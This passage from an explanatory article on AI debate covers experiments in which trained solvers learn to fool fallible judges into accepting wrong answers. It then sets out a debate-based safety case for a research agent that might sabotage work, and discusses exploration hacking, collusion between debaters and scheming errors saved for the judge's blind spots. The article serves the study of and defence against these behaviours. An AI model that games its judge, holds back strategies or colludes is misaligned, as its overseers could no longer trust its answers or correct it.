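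(*k*/*N*)^*n* − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)^*n*.

With *N* = 50, the top solution has a 2 percent chance of selection when *n* is 1 and an 18 percent chance when *n* is 10. Raising *n* therefore simulates a solver that is getting better at producing solutions the judge prefers, and one can do the same separately for the critic.

On programming problems without a critic, stronger selection made solutions more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. Selecting the critic's most effective arguments made no measurable difference in any of the three domains.

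Selection can only pick up tricks that a model already produces. A trick that appears once in a thousand answers has about a 5 percent chance of being among 50 solutions, whereas training can make it common and spread it to other problems. A fixed critic may be enough against the first few tricks but not against a solver that has trained against it for a whole run. The selection study's main test also covered only 28 problems, and the study couldn't rule out small gains from a better critic.

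The quality of the judge also matters. In experiments without training, Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the judge was capable enough. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked whether the speed of judge hacking depends on the judge itself or on how far its ability exceeds the player's. Wang trained two small models on grade-school mathematics, using eight judges in 12 pairings and no critics.

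If the judge's lead were decisive, a judge far ahead of its player should hold out longer. In one comparison planned in advance, the opposite happened. A judge with 3 billion parameters had the larger lead over its player, but training fooled it after about 26 steps. A judge with 7 billion parameters and a smaller lead lasted about 90. (Here "fooled" means that the judge accepts half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected.)

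A judge's initial ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was related to how badly the trained player fooled it. But judges of similar size differed widely. Those with 7 or 8 billion parameters eventually accepted between 37 and 85 percent of the wrong answers they would have rejected at first. With the worst judge, the player's accuracy fell from 33 to 2 percent while the judge accepted almost every answer.

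The tricks were often ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions. One judge accepted a solution that was correct until its last line, which claimed that 5 + 8 + 28 = 31. A critic could point this out in a few words, so a short word limit may do little harm on such problems but much more on difficult ones.

These findings are suggestive at best for the setting DeepMind studied. Only one of Wang's judges was smaller than its player, and that judge could solve about as many problems as the player. Each pairing had two to four runs, and 12 pairings were too few to separate the effect of the judge's ability from the effect of its lead. An AI agent ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under the sole author's direction.

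### The debate safety case

None of these experiments shows that a model trained with debate would be safe to use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute set out what else a developer would have to show. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

The example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Each job lasts about 12 hours and replaces one to two weeks of human work. After each job, the agent sends out a research paper and the developer resets the data centre. The argument that this setup is safe rests on four claims.

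1. Training has brought the players close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong on at most a small share *ε*′ of questions.
3. During use, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, *ε*.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

**Training near equilibrium.** A developer can see when the players have stopped improving, but the players may have settled on strategies that are only better than similar ones. Buhl and colleagues worry most about *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying strategies that would earn a high reward so that training can't reinforce them. For example, it might withhold a counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues know of no reliable way to rule this out. One idea is to train the critic further while the solver stays fixed. If the solver's reward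 hardly falls, that is evidence that the solver wasn't holding back.

The DeepMind experiment provides some evidence about whether training converges. The team matched solvers and critics from slightly different points in training. Early on, later versions of each player beat earlier ones. The critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training and the solver at about 40 percent, with no clear sign that the two were cycling. This is consistent with training reaching a stable point, but doesn't show that it is the right one. The preliminary runs also show why convergence is worthless unless the equilibrium is honest, since a critic that always wins by writing at length may be close to a dishonest equilibrium.

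Using one model for both roles also creates a risk of collusion. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that two misaligned players could work together to fool the judge. Their approach is to start with models that don't yet collude and train them so that neither player gains by starting to. Each model therefore has to be checked for collusion before training begins.

To argue that the agent makes few errors at equilibrium, Buhl and colleagues compare its answers with those of an imaginary process. This process works through every possible argument and counterargument, and simulated human judges rule on each line of debate. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that the process is nearly always right. For the process to be nearly always right, its judges must be accurate and its conclusions must survive small errors. Surviving small errors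 is the stability condition of prover-estimator debate.

The experiments bear most directly on this claim because they measure how training with a fallible judge affects answers. At its peak, the DeepMind solver was still wrong on about 25 percent of problems. Most of these errors were probably due to lack of skill, since the solver trained on true answers was wrong on 23 percent. But Buhl and colleagues count any wrong answer as an error, so a developer would have to include errors due to lack of skill. The safety case also assumes a different protocol, prover-estimator debate, and when Guan and Hou tried to train models with it, the prover hardly changed.

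**No drift in use.** The agent may meet questions unlike those in training, or it may have behaved well only because it was being trained. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose to keep debating its answers and actions while it is in use, and to keep training it on the verdicts. This helps only if further training doesn't make the agent worse. In the DeepMind runs, further training did make it worse when there was no critic, but adding one kept accuracy steady through many more steps, which supports this part of the safety case. The unseen problems came from the same collection as the training problems, however, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the questions change.

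As a stricter check, a version of the model would debate the finished paper *n* times, and the developer would use the paper only if it passed every time. Repetition guards against the judge's random errors, but not against a paper that exploits one of the judge's blind spots. It also makes a true paper more likely to fail, especially against an aggressive critic like the one DeepMind trained. Rejecting true papers would make the agent less useful but not more dangerous.

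**Tolerable harm.** The last claim depends on where the developer uses the agent. If one bad decision can do at most *ρ* of damage and the developer retrains the agent every *k* decisions, the damage before the next correction is at most *ρk*. If *ρ* is $1,000 and *k* is 100, the maximum is $100,000. The argument works only if that amount is small compared with what is at stake.

Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as possible, because a scheming agent might save its errors for cases the judge can't catch. Suppose a job involves 10,000 actions and *ε* is 1 percent, so the agent takes about 100 bad actions on average. The claim would fail if 20 bad actions were enough to ruin the research, but it would be much easier to defend if sabotage took 1,000. The developer has to estimate how many it would take by studying possible attacks, because the training experiments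 don't help with this. The estimate also assumes that the agent can't carry a plan from one job to the next, which is the reason for resetting the data centre.

Some uses allow no such margin, because a single action could be catastrophic. Continued training can't undo that action, so the third and fourth claims both fail. Buhl and colleagues suggest debating possible actions before the agent takes them, but they don't think this would fully solve the problem. Even for the research agent, they say current techniques are not good enough to make the argument strong.
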